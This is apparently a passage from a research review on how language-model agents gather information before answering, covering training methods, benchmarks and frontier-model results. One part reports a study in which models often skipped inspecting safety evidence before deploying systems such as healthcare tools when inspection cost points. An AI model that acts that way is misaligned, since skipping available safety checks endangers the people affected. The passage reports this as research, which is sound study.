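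RLVB also differs from GRPO in more than the reward. During RLVB's training games, the teacher's action replaces the agent's with a probability that starts at one half, and some games begin with random lifts or moves. The agent therefore practises in situations that an agent that guesses early would rarely reach. RLVB agents also write down their beliefs, unlike the GRPO agents. A second learning rule with the same kind of reward improved accuracy by 10.4 points, which suggests that the reward matters a lot, but no experiment isolates its effect.

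Nath and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a secret number by asking questions. They trained one version with GRPO and another with ECHO, using the same environment and reward, most of which depended on how many remaining candidates a question ruled out. GRPO gave every question the total reward for the whole episode, while ECHO gave each question its own reward. The ECHO version found the number in 45.3% of games and the GRPO version in 14.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model with no training on the game, found it in 43.1%.

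### Frontier models that stop looking

The most advanced commercial models also stop too early. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on the full version of the kitchen tasks, in which the model moves the robot itself. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 23.8% of episodes, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 23.2%. These figures can't be compared with the 59.3% in the table above, because scripts moved the robot in those tests.

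Liu and colleagues analysed three models in detail and found that missing evidence was the largest cause of failure, accounting for 39% of failures for GPT-6 Astra, 38% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41% for GPT-6.1 Sol. In 23 to 25% of failures, an object stayed hidden in a drawer, box or other place that the agent never opened, although that place had typically been in view at least five times. Failed movements accounted for 19 to 23% of failures. The models succeeded in 72 to 81% of trials when Liu and colleagues gave them the missing information and tested single skills.

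An experiment with hidden objects supports the same conclusion. Success fell by 8 to 10 points when objects started out of view or under a cover. Missing evidence caused all the additional failures, and wrong decisions and failed movements did not increase.

Some early submissions may have been sensible. Each episode allowed 200 decisions, and running out counted as a failure, as did a wrong submission. An agent with few decisions left therefore lost nothing by submitting unfinished work. GPT-6 Astra almost always submitted, and 27% of its submissions were correct.

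Searches through documents and records give similar results. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests whether agents can find the item that a speaker is referring to. In 70 to 92% of their failures, the stronger models never found the right item. When they did find it, they chose it 87 to 91% of the time. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a result from another test, SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of episodes.

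*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) examined whether models will give up points for information. The model could inspect safety evidence before deploying a system, for example in healthcare. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150 and cancelling gave 0. Inspecting used up to 60 points. If a problem has probability p and always causes a failure, inspecting first saves an average of 150p points compared with deploying without inspecting. That is 15 points when p is 10% and 105 when it is 70%, so at 70% inspecting is better than deploying without it even when it uses the full 60 points.

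Tafveez changed one detail at a time in cases where a model had skipped the inspection. Raising the stated probability to 70% made o3 inspect in 9% of these cases, GPT-5.5 in 19%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 66%. Removing the price changed the decision in 91 to 100% of cases. Some of the skipped problems were minor, so not every skip was a mistake. But the models justified almost all their decisions in terms of expected value, which depends on probability as much as on price.

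### Agents that ask too much

An agent can also gather information for too long. In an example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), an agent has to pay to inspect each of 14 options. An untrained and a trained agent both found the best option, worth 93.29, after a few inspections. The untrained agent went on to inspect all 14, paid 134 and finished at −40.71, while the trained agent stopped after eight, paid 27 and finished at 66.29.

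In another example from the same paper, the untrained agent bought one item before learning the value of the others, while the trained agent examined all eight first. These are selected examples, but they show that training can lead an agent to gather more or less information, depending on how valuable that information is.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely stop searching when they judge the results useless. When the prompt stated how many actions were allowed, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did answer, but when a source kept failing, 51 to 79% of their answers came at the last allowed action. Qwen2.5-7B did better with one added cue than under an externally enforced stopping rule, but only because it stopped early regardless of what it had found. As with RLVB's untrained models, the agents' written judgements had little effect on when they stopped.

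Among larger models, the kind of mistake varies by developer. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on questions whose answers lay in one or two scientific papers. GPT-5.3 codex and GPT-5.4 had answered too early on 34 to 44% of the two-paper questions they got wrong. In 61 to 89% of cases, Gemini-3 Flash and the DeepSeek and Kimi models kept reading after they had read the one paper they needed.

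Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 almost always wrote a private note before answering, but they were less accurate overall (77.5% and 76.6%) than GPT-5.3 codex (82.5%). Gemini-3 Pro, which Park and colleagues call balanced, scored highest at 89.1%.

### Choosing questions while the agent runs

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether language models explore when they learn only from the text in their prompt. The models played slot machines with a written record of earlier pulls. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and summarized each machine's results, which gave the model the counts a Bayesian player would need.

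Later work still uses this kind of test. *DORA Explorer* (2026) adds a schedule from outside the model that favours exploration early and exploitation later. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that models' existing associations with words bias their exploration.

Another approach calculates the value of each question while the agent runs. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, apply it to games such as Twenty Questions. On each turn, the method does the following:

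1. The language model proposes many possible answers, and the method removes those that conflict with earlier replies.
2. The model proposes a set of questions.
3. For each question, the method estimates how uncertain the reply is, then subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the answer were known.
4. It asks the question with the largest difference, which is the expected information gain.

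If the remaining candidates are people, "Is this person European?" may divide them well. The answer to a question about their taste in heavy metal is equally uncertain, but it would be almost as uncertain if the agent knew who the person was, so the agent would learn very little from it.

BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 points over asking the model for its next question. Choudhury and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, became confident too soon and often proposed answers that conflicted with earlier replies. Both faults worsened as the conversation got longer, which may explain part of the gain from removing inconsistent answers.

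Expected information gain ranks questions but does not determine when to stop asking. For that, the agent needs the value of information, which *Value of Information* (2026) proposes calculating for one question at a time. The agent subtracts the penalty for asking from each question's value, asks the question with the highest net value, and acts if none is positive. In the cups game with two cups left, lifting one is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Because the calculation covers only one question at a time, it can miss two questions that are useful only together.

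Other researchers build the calculation into training. According to Sin and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to imitate a Bayesian assistant (*Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, 2026). RLVB also uses a Bayesian teacher, but its teacher scores the agent's own actions and explicitly assigns a value to stopping.

### What changes for deployed agents

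Developers who measure only final accuracy cannot tell supported answers from lucky ones. Over the three benchmarks, untrained Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly with sufficient evidence in 11.0% of episodes and correctly without it in 11.5%. After RLVB, correct answers with sufficient evidence rose to 36.1%, and those without it fell to 8.0%. Wrong answers despite sufficient evidence also rose, from 1.7% to 14.1%, because the agent reached the decisive evidence more often but sometimes misread it. Recording the evidence available at the time of each answer would show whether an agent answers without enough evidence or misreads the evidence it has.

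Asking the agent to check itself helps only in some settings. Sin and colleagues rejected the agent's first answer in each episode and asked it to confirm that the evidence was sufficient. Accuracy rose by 6.1 to 11.3 points on RoboQuest but changed by at most 1.9 points on the other two benchmarks. A stricter rule could block any answer while the agent's written belief lists several possibilities. On the table-top tasks, this rule would miss 38 to 72% of the early answers, because the agent's written belief already listed a single answer.

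Developers can also make important checks compulsory or deduct no points for them. In one of Tafveez's experiments, all four models inspected every time when inspection lost them no points and created no further duties. When inspection lost them 60 points, the inspection rate fell to 18% for o3, 32% for Sonnet 4.6, 33% for GPT-5.5 and 72% for Opus 4.8.

### What small models cannot settle

Sin and colleagues trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Nath and colleagues used models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Nath and colleagues leave open whether much larger models would need credit for each question, since they may track their beliefs better without it. The frontier-model tests show that some large models also stop too early, but don't explain why. Liu and colleagues recorded what the models saw and did, but could not compare the models' beliefs with an exact posterior.

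Frontier models also differ from one another. One RoboQuest task requires the agent to slide a chain of bolts in the right order, and in some versions a cover hides which bolts block which. On puzzles of the same length, the cover reduced Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from 94.4% to 36.8%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94.4% of the time without the cover and 96.4% with it, but the cover increased its average number of decisions from 85 to 120. It could work out the order by trial and error, so the other models' failures on this task do not show a limit common to all large models.

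RLVB also needs more information than most real tasks provide. Its simulator must contain every possible answer and the probability of each observation, and in all its training games the hidden answer determines the result of each action. The trained agents did still delay their answers in RoboQuest, where no exact posterior exists. To train directly on open-ended tasks such as medical diagnosis, developers would have to estimate the posterior, and an overconfident estimate would reward the agent for answering too soon.
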